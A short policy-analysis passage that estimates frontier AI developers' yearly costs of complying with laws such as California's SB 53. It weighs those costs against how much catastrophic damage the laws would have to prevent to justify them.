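If ten developers each spent $13.6 million a year complying with the frontier laws, they would spend $136 million together. By a rough calculation, the laws would justify that spending if they prevented about one disaster every seven years that would cause $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage. They would also justify it if they reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.14 percentage points. Nobody can yet measure a change that small, so the case for these laws depends on judgements about how likely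 such disasters are and whether the checks would catch the causes.
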